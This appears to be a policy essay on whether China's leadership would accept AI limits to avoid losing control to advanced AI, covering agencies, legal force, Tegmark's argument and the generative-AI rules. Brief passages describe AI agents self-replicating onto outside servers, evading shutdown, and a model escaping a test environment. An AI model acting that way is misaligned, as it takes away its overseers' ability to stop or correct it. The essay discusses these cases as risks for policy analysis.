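# Would China's leadership accept AI rules to avoid losing control to advanced AI?

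## Two meanings of control, and who makes AI policy in China

China and the United States are the two main developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) directs the Chinese state and tightly controls information, companies, officials and public life. This gives some people hope. Their claim, the control argument, is that a ruling party that relies on control should dislike machines that nobody can control, so the leadership (Xi Jinping and the Party's top bodies) may want limits on advanced AI for its own reasons.

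It matters because American policy relies on the opposite assumption, that China would press on whatever the Americans did. In September 2026, with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all warning about the risks of AI, Donald Trump refused to slow its development because Washington could not let China get ahead, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026). If Beijing wants some restraint anyway, the case for racing is weaker, though some of it remains, since a government can want limits at home and still refuse to fall behind abroad.

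### Control over people, control over machines

Political control is the Party's hold over information, companies, officials and public life. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China and AI, traces it to the idea of *shehui guanli*, or "managing society", which holds that society is naturally unstable and that the authorities must watch it, regulate it and sometimes suppress parts of it to avert chaos. Chinese leaders learned from the crisis of 1989 and the fall of the Soviet Union to catch grievances before they became political challenges. They therefore use censorship and street cameras, divide neighbourhoods into small monitored blocks, and ban independent organising. Political control has always meant giving up some growth, and the Party has weighed one against the other. The essay adds that the authorities never aimed at total censorship, partly because catching up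 in science required some openness.

Loss of control is something else. It means AI systems acting against or beyond human command in ways people cannot stop or reverse.

A chatbot that tells a user in Chengdu that the Party has governed badly threatens political control, but its operator can still switch it off or filter its answers the same day. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would be out of its operator's control if it copied itself onto outside servers and worked around every attempt to shut it down. That would be true even if the agent never mentioned politics or repeated Party slogans the whole time.

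A rule can limit a chatbot's influence on the public without helping operators control an AI agent. According to a summary by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, China's binding rules on generative AI require a provider to pass a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator if its public service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The duty therefore depends on the service's power to sway or assemble people. A model that a company uses only in-house, to write code on its own servers, has no public audience, so it would not trigger this duty however good it was at evading its operators. Conversely, a rule requiring warehouse agents to have a working off switch would not help censors.

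Some measures, such as a registry of who is building which model and tests before release, serve both kinds of control. This overlap is probably the strongest point in favor of the control argument, but it also makes official language hard to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". In 2018 Xi told officials to ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, which both a censor and an engineer worried about runaway agents could have taken as an instruction to them.

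### Who decides

Ministries and agencies issue almost all of China's AI regulations, but the Party bodies above them hold the real political power. This account comes from *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment. The paper, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, contains the fullest public map of the system, though Sheehan calls parts of the map informed speculation because outsiders can barely see the internal politics.

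Xi, the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee are at the top of China's political system. Xi decides some matters himself, but not all. He chose to cancel the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group, and he tied himself personally to the zero-Covid policy. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, July 2023) suggests that he was less directly involved in the AI rules. State media had not described him as directing them, the texts lacked the uncompromising style of his interventions, and many provisions could be traced to academics and think tanks. In the paper's account, Xi set the direction and acted as the final check, and no agency would contradict his expressed wishes. Three years later, he said in a speech at a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

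The main body on the security side is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which has written and enforced most of the binding AI rules. It also serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. For most of its time regulating AI, the CAC focused on what it calls "content security", meaning political speech. Over roughly the past two years, Sheehan reports, it has widened its attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of agents, and organisations under it have published guidance that covers loss of human control. The CAC now handles much of the work on that risk too. It is close to the top leadership, but it tends to focus on domestic matters and has little experience of discussing technical rules with foreign officials.

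The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article that, according to ABC Color, treats AI as a new avenue of great-power rivalry. He asked for tighter supervision of data, algorithms and computing infrastructure, and complained that "certain nations" use national security as a pretext to hold others back. He also named American models as a danger to Chinese infrastructure. This suggests that the ministry is worried in large part about other countries' AI.

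Two other bodies are mainly responsible for growth. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in factories and products. At its press conference in early December 2026, officials put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) and over 6,600 companies, and promised more work on advanced chips and fundamental algorithms, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, runs the drive to spread AI through the economy. After ChatGPT appeared and the gap with the United States alarmed top leaders, they apparently also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, though they never announced this. Since mid-2023, the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations, so a growth agency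 is involved when the CAC writes security rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which advises the leadership on where the science is heading, also tends to favor growth.

None of these agencies has only one role. The CAC is a named author of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan for more AI in industry, and MIIT co-signs the CAC's regulations. China has no strong body whose main job is preventing loss of control. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, an alliance of existing institutions under the NDRC, but Sheehan finds it unclear whether it has any power its members didn't already have.

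### Which documents bind

The documents Beijing issues differ a good deal in force, though foreign reporting tends to call them all "rules". The table ranks them by how strictly companies must obey them.

| Document | Who issues it | Force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Overrides everything below it | No comprehensive AI law as of August 2026 |
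| Binding regulation | State Council, or a ministry or agency such as the CAC | Compulsory; the State Council's regulations outrank a ministry's rules | The Interim Measures, on public generative AI services |
| Mandatory standard | State standards authorities | Compulsory for products and services | A standard for AI agent safety, still in drafting |
| Recommended standard | Standards authorities and industry bodies | The state encourages companies to use it | Any industry standard on AI |
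| Framework, opinions, notice | Ministries, agencies, expert committees | No force of law | The Safety Governance Framework, on AI risks |
| Speech | Leaders and officials | None in law | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 |
| Journal or newspaper article | Scholars and officials | None | Chen Yixin's article, September 2026 |

The upper rows follow the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text. Ministries and agencies may make rules, but Article 91 bars them from adding to anyone's obligations without grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. An agency may find such grounds in existing statutes, but a hard cap on the capability of models that companies may train would be a large new obligation and would probably need backing from higher up. Such a cap could therefore fairly be read as a decision of the leadership. The Central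 Military Commission makes regulations for the armed forces separately.

Companies in China must apply mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" them to apply the rest, according to LexisNexis' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)*. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, according to China Justice Observer.

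Lower-level documents cause the most confusion. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions on AI agents, asking developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour and naming "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* calls these "rules" that "require" things of developers. The Library of Congress's *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) tests for legal force by whether a text has an order signed by the Premier or the head of a department. Without one, the text is a "regulatory document", typically titled "opinions", and should not have the force of law. Judging by their title, a company would not break the law by ignoring the agent opinions, but they are a sign of what is coming.

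China has been slow to adopt a national AI law. In June 2023 the State Council said it would start preparing a draft, and Sheehan thought then that one could appear in late 2023 or 2024. In August 2026 China was still governing AI through separate measures for separate technologies, and the draft laws in circulation were scholars' proposals without legal effect, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. That same month a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, a stage well before a bill.

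One objection to ranking documents at all is that Xi and the Party can disregard their own rules whenever they like. Sheehan grants that this has some basis in reality but answers that the rules still change what companies build. Both points seem right, since regulations constrain companies but hardly constrain the leadership. Legal force also differs from political weight. A sentence from Xi ranks near the bottom of the table, yet officials will spend years putting it into practice.

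### Four grades of accepting rules

"Would China accept AI rules?" has no single answer, because accepting can mean very different things. Four grades keep them apart.

1. *Limits on what AI says.* Developers must stop their models from producing forbidden content.
2. *Domestic limits on what AI can do.* The state restricts the abilities or actions of AI systems at home, whatever other countries do.
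3. *Limits matched by a rival.* China holds back on condition that the United States does too.
4. *Limits open to outside verification.* China lets another party to an agreement check that it is keeping its side.

China reached grade 1 years ago, and political control is enough to explain that, without fears about runaway AI. The control argument applies most directly to grade 2, though that grade is broad. It covers anything from an off switch on a delivery robot to a ban on training the largest models. Grade 3 requires some trust in Washington as well as the fear of losing control. Sheehan expects little at grade 3 for now. He thinks the most important actions will be domestic, perhaps with some light coordination between the two countries.

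The Party's instinct for control favours grade 2 but may well work against grade 4, because a Party that guards information would have to let outsiders look into its best laboratories. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies of the kind Anthropic advocates, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published in Prothom Alo. Chinese standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments, but this remains grade 2 because an assessor hired by the developer gives a foreign government no way to check anything.

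### Costly and costless evidence

Xi gave up nothing by making his statement about human control. A leader who feared losing control of AI would make it, but so would one who only wanted a good reception in Shanghai. A rule that makes the state give up something it wants, such as growth, exports or a military advantage, is much stronger evidence of that fear, because a leader who only wanted a good reception would have no reason to adopt it.

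The Party has accepted such economic losses for political control. When Jack Ma's Ant Group grew too powerful, regulators stopped its listing and forced it to restructure, during a wider crackdown on technology companies. A December 2024 opinion article in The Diplomat links that crackdown to a fall in Chinese startups from over 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024, and to a fall in money raised by yuan venture funds from a peak of $125 billion in 2017 to $5.38 billion. Those figures surely overstate the effect, since both baselines predate the crackdown and the pandemic fell in between. Even so, the leadership hurt an industry it valued to keep companies in line. This isn't evidence of what it would do to avoid losing control to AI, and it reconsidered the balance between political control and growth once ChatGPT showed how far ahead the Americans were.

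A harder case came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporters of frontier models would need a licence above certain thresholds, including two trillion parameters (the internal values that a model learns) or 10^26 computing operations in training. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the draft would ban outright the export of AI that is highly capable at writing malicious code, escaping test environments and replicating itself. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson used the language of loss of control, saying that one aim was to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The same measure would also restrict Chinese developers who are looking for customers abroad, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* expects it to hamper them.

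The proposed export ban is weaker evidence than it looks. The text was a draft, only a duty to register exports took effect immediately, and open-source models would get automatic licences. The aim may also have been leverage over other countries, since the technologies added to the export catalogue in recent years have mostly been ones that give China such leverage, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Above all, an export ban restricts who gets a dangerous system. A Chinese company could still build a self-replicating model and run it in China without breaching the ban, so the proposal is not a grade 2 limit on what AI can do.

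The mandatory standard for agents could be a clearer test of whether the state will slow AI adoption to keep humans in control. The State Council wants agents and smart devices in use across most of the economy by 2027. If the final standard forces companies to delay or withhold agents that would help meet that target, the state will have given up some progress for human control. If it only requires paperwork that companies already produce, the state will have given up very little. Even that result would not prove indifference, because a leadership that thinks the danger is years away has no reason to make that sacrifice yet.

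## The argument that a ruling party has its own reason to restrain AI

The best-known version of the control argument comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety think tank. He made it in late 2024 in an essay, *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), and in a CNBC interview that Newsio reprinted. He told CNBC that even if the United States did not exist, China would have a reason not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because its government wants to stay in control and AGI would end that control.

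### Tegmark's case

Tegmark wrote the essay against the strategy its supporters call the "entente". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes it as a plan for a coalition of democracies to take the lead in powerful AI by securing its chip supply, scaling up quickly and keeping key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support, until the adversaries gave up competing.

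Tegmark calls this a suicide race rather than an ordinary arms race, because he thinks both sides lose if either one finishes. Engineers, he argues, are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He says most current safety training teaches models not to say bad things but doesn't determine what they would do if they could act freely. In a November 2024 statement, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, he added that a system better than people at general reasoning would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very fast.

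His alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that serve specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for drugs and aircraft, and companies would have to prove that their systems met them. AGI would stay off the market until someone could show quantitatively that it was controllable, and the standards for the riskiest systems would also cover development. Each country would do this for its own sake. China and the United States would have a reason to align their standards and press everyone else to follow only after they had set their own.

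Tegmark singled out the Party in a reply to a reader below the essay, not in its main text. He wrote that the Party has no interest in disempowering itself by letting a Chinese company build uncontrollable AGI, just after saying the same of the United States. His argument therefore has little to do with authoritarian rule, since it applies to any government that wants to keep governing, and this weakens it as a claim about China in particular. Washington has the same motive, yet Trump was still refusing to slow down in September 2026, so the motive may not be enough to restrain Beijing either.

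In the same reply, Tegmark explained the gap by saying that leaders in both countries had not yet understood the payoffs. He blamed a well-funded campaign to convince them that companies would solve the control problem in time. He therefore concedes that in 2024 the Party was not yet acting on its reason to hold back.

### What Musk told Chinese officials

To support his case, Tegmark told CNBC about a high-level meeting with Chinese officials in early 2023 that Elon Musk had described to him. Musk warned the officials that a superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field, would control China in the Party's place. Some of them had never thought about this, and they reacted strongly. Less than a month later, Tegmark said, China released its first AI regulations.

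Musk had already told part of the story on 12 July 2023, in a live audio discussion with two members of Congress. According to the South China Morning Post, he said he had warned senior leaders during a three-day visit at the end of May. He thought the warning had "resonated", since no government wants a digital superintelligence to unseat it. Both accounts trace back to Musk, so they don't corroborate each other.

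Musk met China's foreign minister on 30 May, according to The Washington Times (2023), and flew out of Shanghai on 1 June, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023). Given the dates of the rules, the visit cannot have had the effect that Tegmark described.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms take effect |
| 10 January 2023 | Rules on "deep synthesis", AI that generates or alters media, take effect |
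| 11 April 2023 | The CAC publishes its draft rules on generative AI |
| 30 May to 1 June 2023 | Musk visits Beijing and Shanghai |
| 13 July 2023 | The CAC and other agencies publish the final text, the Interim Measures |
| 15 August 2023 | The Interim Measures take effect |

The draft came out seven weeks before Musk arrived, and the final text six weeks after he left. China had already regulated AI before the draft. The visit could have influenced the final text, but that text was looser than the draft, and officials alarmed by Musk would probably have made it stricter. It also dealt mainly with the output of public chatbots, which has little to do with superintelligence.

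A warning in March would fit both "early 2023" and "less than a month", but Musk said he gave the warning on the May trip. Sheehan also traced many provisions of China's AI rules to academics and think tanks.

Musk could still plausibly have delivered the warning to someone important. He met the ministers for commerce and technology, and Reuters reported an unannounced meeting with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the Party's sixth-ranking official. But he also had reasons to speak well of his hosts. Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, and he admitted to "some vested interests in China", the journalist Anna Edgerton reported. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China and took part in the discussion, feared that the warning would not be enough even if Chinese leaders took it seriously, according to NBC San Diego.

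At most, the anecdote suggests that officials take notice when someone raises the idea of a machine displacing the Party. If some of them really had not considered it before, the Party's desire for control had not by itself made them worry about AI.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. The leadership values staying in control above the other gains that AI could bring.
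2. It believes that AGI may be uncontrollable.
3. It comes to believe this in time to act.
4. It can restrain its own developers.
5. Restraint does not leave it worse off against rivals.

**Valuing control.** The Party does trade some control for growth. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) divides recent Chinese AI policy into eras: minimal regulation from 2017 to early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, and then a loosening to revive the economy until early 2025. But the Party was only adjusting how tightly it supervised companies, not risking its own survival. The control argument needs only the premise that the Party won't trade its survival for growth. That premise is solid, though it is just as true of most other governments.

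Chinese officials clearly know the idea that AGI may be uncontrollable. Since 2024, China's Safety Governance Framework has said that nobody can rule out future AI that copies itself and seeks power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.

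Leaders can know about a danger without thinking it likely, and other evidence suggests that China's leaders put different dangers first. In his September article, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, ranked regime security first among six AI risks. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* reports that he meant hostile forces using foreign models to spread harmful messages. Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that he did not mention human extinction. Chen's ministry exists to find foreign enemies, so his list may not match Xi's. Even so, Smith (2026) was still writing that month, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, that somebody needed to make China "properly scared".

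Fear of AI might not be enough to restrain a government either. One reader of Tegmark's essay pointed out that a government may want to build a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory, to learn what its enemies could soon have. The more dangerous it thinks the system is, the more it will spend on getting one to study. Fear would restrain leaders only if they believed that AGI would escape even from their own laboratory.

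**Believing in AGI in time.** Several experts long insisted that China's government and labs were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously, according to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). That no longer describes the labs. DeepSeek plans to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and Zhipu will put money from its stock-market listing toward the same goal, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*.

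Chinese developers are also trying to catch up with Anthropic on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), calls it a critical pathway to AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that he also warns it would create new risks for human oversight.

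jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so, the people best placed to brief the leadership expect AI to be a very valuable product, and hardly anyone is telling the leadership to expect a rival. Self-improving AI could also leave little time between a convincing warning and the loss of control.

China's leadership might learn the lesson sooner from minor incidents. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the same Reuters report in The Straits Times. The leadership therefore has a Chinese example and doesn't have to take the word of American executives.

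The Ant Group affair showed that the Party can stop a company once it decides to. Noticing a dangerous model in time is harder, especially if the developer plans to release it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Such a model can't be recalled after release. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* focused on whether Beijing had any mechanism for catching a dangerous model before release.

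ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, by the same team, sketches three ways Beijing might respond when a Chinese lab matches Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. The state could allow the model's release with little interference, give access to ministries first and trusted companies next, or keep it inside labs and ministries permanently. These are scenarios rather than predictions, but in all three the model exists. Restricting who may use it would serve political control very well but do much less to prevent loss of control, since a model able to escape from a company's servers could probably escape from a ministry's too.

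Another reader of Tegmark's essay raised a longer-term problem. He expected that, as hardware and algorithms improved, self-improving AI would become possible in small data centres within ten years and later on home computers. To enforce a ban, governments would have to monitor ever smaller machines and inspect each other's secret military sites. The Party is better equipped than most governments to monitor its own citizens' computers, but that doesn't help it inspect American bases.

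**Not losing out to rivals.** Tegmark avoids this premise by imagining that the United States does not exist. A reader commenting on his essay objected that leaders might accept some risk of losing control to AGI if the alternative was the other side taking over. Either country could also set strict standards for consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its military.

Tegmark's answer is that uncontrollable AGI is worth nothing to whoever builds it, so neither country needs a promise from the other before holding back. This is the weakest of the argument's five premises, because it holds only if both countries are nearly certain that control will fail. If China's leadership thinks the Americans have a fair chance of controlling AGI, holding back could mean living under a rival with overwhelming power. American companies give it reason to fear this. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls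 it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Party in AI. An older South China Morning Post column, *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, shares Tegmark's worry that the Party could not control a superintelligence, but still concludes that Beijing must compete to win.

### A one-country example

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the argument is in the case most favourable to it, where China is the only country in the world. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what the leadership wants.

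Suppose the leadership values staying in power without AGI at 1, staying in power with AGI under control at 1.5, because of the extra wealth and strength, and losing control at 0. If *p* is the chance of keeping control, building AGI is worth 1.5 × *p* on average, which is greater than 1 only when *p* exceeds two thirds. The leadership would therefore go ahead at a 90% chance of keeping control, when building is worth 1.35, but hold back at 50%, when it is worth 0.75.

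Changing the assumptions moves the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Value of not building | Value of controlled AGI | Building pays if the chance of keeping control exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1.5 | 67% |
| AGI adds little | 1 | 1.1 | 91% |
| AGI adds a great deal | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Only an 80% chance of staying in power without AGI | 0.8 | 1.5 | 53% |
| The same 80%, and the leadership cares about nothing except power | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |

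The second row is based on the assumption that the Party's rule is perfectly safe without AGI. Under that assumption, a leadership that cares about power and hardly anything else gains little from AGI's other benefits, so it should insist on near certainty of keeping control before building, which supports the control argument. In the last row, the Party's rule is not perfectly safe without AGI, and controlled AGI would make it secure. A leadership that wants only power then compares its chance of staying in power without AGI with its chance of keeping control of AGI if it builds it. If it puts the first chance at 80%, it builds when the second is higher than 80%. If it feels less secure and puts the first at 60%, it builds when the second is higher than 60%.

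Two leaderships could therefore value control equally and still make opposite choices, because they disagree about the chance of controlling AGI. Tegmark thinks that chance is very low on the present course, and a leader who agreed with him would have a strong reason not to build it. If the chance were 10%, controlled AGI would have to be worth more than ten times the status quo to justify building it. A leader who put the chance at 95% would build it in every row of the table.

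In this example, a leadership that cares only about its own power scores a popular uprising and human extinction the same, at 0. If it also cares about what happens to the country, it should score loss of control to AI lower than an ordinary fall from power. Scoring loss of control at −1 instead of 0 raises the starting threshold from 67% to 80%.

### Why leaders might build it anyway

The most obvious reason is that AI may look like the best tool of political control yet. Anthropic predicts in a paper that AI will soon be powerful enough for repression on an unprecedented scale. Studies reach different conclusions about how much AI strengthens authoritarian rule, but the Party clearly finds it useful. In the example, this raises the value of controlled AGI and lowers the threshold.

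Tegmark could answer that surveillance and censorship don't need AGI, so the Party can have its tools without taking the risk. That answer works well for face recognition but less well for general-purpose models. His readers complained that he defines tool AI as AI that people can control, which doesn't settle whether people can control a system broad enough to be useful. One of them asked where OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model released in 2024, would fit, and saw no obvious way to give a confident numerical guarantee of its safety. A government that kept buying slightly better tools could reach AGI without deciding to build it.

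Autocrats may also trust their own ability to stay in control. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI capabilities out of fear for Party rule. She said similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while building a regulatory system to limit what the technology may do at home.

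The Party's experience with the internet is a good precedent for keeping political control over how AI is used, but a poor one for keeping control of AI itself. The Party controlled the internet by putting pressure on the companies that ran it and the people who used it, and it has never had to control software that acts on its own. Its past success still affects what leaders believe, and those who remember foreigners predicting that the internet would bring them down may discount warnings about AI.

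Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, thinks such confidence would be a mistake. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states guide people's behaviour by threatening them, but an AI agent feels no fear, has no body to imprison, and can move abroad or copy itself. Veitch also considers loyalty one of the virtues a strong state depends on most, and a machine can only simulate loyalty to the nation or the Party. He adds that a government without elections depends on growth for its legitimacy. If AI delivers that growth by making workers redundant, the state must manage large numbers of discontented people at the same time as software it can't discipline.

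This argument comes from legal theory, and it overlooks the engineers who run AI agents. The state can still punish them, and they can retrain or delete an agent, so Veitch's worry applies mainly to agents that have already escaped their operators' control. His argument also supports the control argument less than it first appears to, because he believes that no existing state, democratic or authoritarian, can restrain autonomous AI. If he is right, the Party has a strong motive to hold AI back but no means of doing so.

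Even leaders willing to take the danger seriously might not hear about it. In the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far above the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports while peasants starved. An AI lab with a national target to meet, or a ministry that has promised results, has a similar reason to play down a bad test result. Suppose the engineers privately put the chance of keeping control at 55%, but the figure has risen to 75% by the time it reaches the Politburo. In the starting case, the leadership would then build a system that it should leave alone, given its engineers' real estimate.

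Some of the bad news is public, though. Tang gave his warning openly, and Kimi K3 was tested in Britain, where Chinese officials could not suppress the results. But Beijing can dismiss foreign warnings as manoeuvres. When Amodei called in September 2026 for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop frontier AI, the nationalist tabloid *Global Times* accused him of a "hidden agenda" against China's AI industry, according to Vesti.bg.

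Sceptics also say that a country gives up nothing by warning against the most dangerous AI systems when it can't yet build them. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, according to Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. This is a fair reason to discount Xi's sentence about human control. But Beijing has professed less restraint than these sceptics suppose. Xi asked for human control but not for a slowdown. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown either, and when American executives did, China dismissed the alarm as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke.

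That refusal doesn't prove that the leadership is unafraid. Amodei's plan for pacing included keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, so agreeing would have meant accepting second place. The position will change if Chinese labs catch up, because the leadership would then have something real to give up by holding them back. According to ChinaTalk, Tang predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year.

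## China's binding rules on generative AI

Since 2021 China has issued binding rules on recommendation feeds, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions. Companies have to spend money and change their products to obey them, so the rules are better evidence of the state's priorities than speeches are. Comparing the draft and final versions of the chatbot rules also shows what regulators gave up when industry complained and what they kept.

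### Feeds and deepfakes

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the wording of the first two regulations back through years of state media and policy debate, and finds that they grew out of the Party's worries about online content. In 2017 the Party turned against news apps such as ByteDance's Toutiao, which used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. This reduced the Party's control over which stories came first.

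The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, do not use the term "artificial intelligence". They require companies to "actively transmit positive energy" and to be able to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to fit "mainstream value orientations". Other provisions came from outside the Party. In 2020 a magazine article about delivery workers, whose apps set them dangerous routes and deadlines, caused a public outcry. Within a year the regulators had added protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm.

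Regulators signed the next set of rules, on synthetic media, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the rules took effect in January 2023. Face-swap videos had made officials worry about deepfakes, and Tencent popularised the milder term "deep synthesis", which the regulators adopted. Providers must label generated content, review users' requests and the results, and keep out "fake news".

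Both regulations and the later chatbot rules rely on a registry. A company whose algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilise people must tell the CAC how it trained and deployed the algorithm and submit its own assessment of the algorithm's security. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, according to Sheehan's 2023 paper.

That paper lists the motives behind the rules. Control of information comes first, followed by AI's effects on people's lives and China's ambition to lead the industry. A reputation for good AI governance is a small bonus. The paper does not list loss of control, although in September 2021 an expert committee linked to the science ministry had already published non-binding ethical norms under which humans should keep control of AI.

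This omission may reflect the CAC's job of policing online content more than the leadership's views. If the science ministry had drafted China's first AI regulations, they might have dealt more with research and less with trending topics. But the leadership let the CAC go first, which suggests that it considered content the most urgent AI problem.

### What the Interim Measures require

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The English text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, has 24 articles.

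Article 4 contains the main political rules. Providers and users must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and may not generate content that incites people to subvert the state, overturn the socialist system or split the country. The article also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy, and people's physical and mental health, so much of it would be familiar to a European regulator.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible, as the producer of online content, for what its model generates. A chatbot writes a new answer for every user, so the provider cannot check each one in advance as a newspaper checks its articles, but is still responsible for them all. If the provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating the content, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

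Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. Article 19 entitles inspectors to information about the training data and how the algorithm works, and to any technical help they need. Under Article 21, regulators can issue warnings and correction orders for violations that no other law covers, and can suspend the service in serious cases.

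Under Article 2, the Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. In-house models are therefore exempt from all the duties above, not just the security assessment.

It is less clear whether the Measures cover open-weight models. Article 22 defines providers to include companies that offer their models through programming interfaces, but it doesn't mention publishing a model for download. A developer could argue that publishing the weights is not a "service", and that whoever builds a chatbot on them is the provider. If regulators accepted this argument, the Measures would not cover open-weight releases, which nobody can recall once the weights have been downloaded.

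### From the draft to the final text

The CAC published its draft on its own on 11 April 2023, and seven agencies issued the final version in July. The table compares the two, using DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: public services, with research and development also mentioned | Art. 2: public services only; research and in-house use exempt | Narrower |
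| Political content | Art. 4: output must reflect socialist values; no subversion or separatism | Art. 4: much the same, plus a ban on harming the nation's image | Kept |
| Accuracy | Art. 4: output must be "true and accurate" | Art. 4: "effective measures" to make it more accurate | Softer |
| Security assessment | Art. 6: before any public service | Art. 17: only for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Narrower |
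| Quality of training data | Art. 7: provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7: "effective measures" to improve them | Softer |
| Copyright in training data | Art. 7: no infringing content | Art. 7: no infringement of others' rights | Kept |
| Overreliance and addiction | Art. 10: protect all users | Art. 10: protect minors | Narrower |
| Profiling of users | Art. 11: banned | No equivalent | Dropped |
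| Forbidden output | Art. 15: filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Art. 14: stop, remove, retrain and report; no deadline | Mixed |
| Misuse by users | Art. 19: suspend or end service, for example for writing malicious software | Art. 14: act against illegal activity, keep records and report it | Mixed |
| Inspections | Art. 17: supply information about data and algorithms | Art. 19: much the same, plus technical and data support | Tighter |
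| Foreign services | No equivalent | Art. 20: authorities can have them blocked | New |
| Penalties | Art. 20: suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: suspension; fines only under other laws | Softer |

No developer could have met the draft's requirements on accuracy and data quality. Companies train large models on text from millions of websites, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true or that a language model will never invent a fact. Strict enforcement of the draft would have kept every chatbot in China off the market, so the final text requires developers only to make an effort toward accuracy and data quality.

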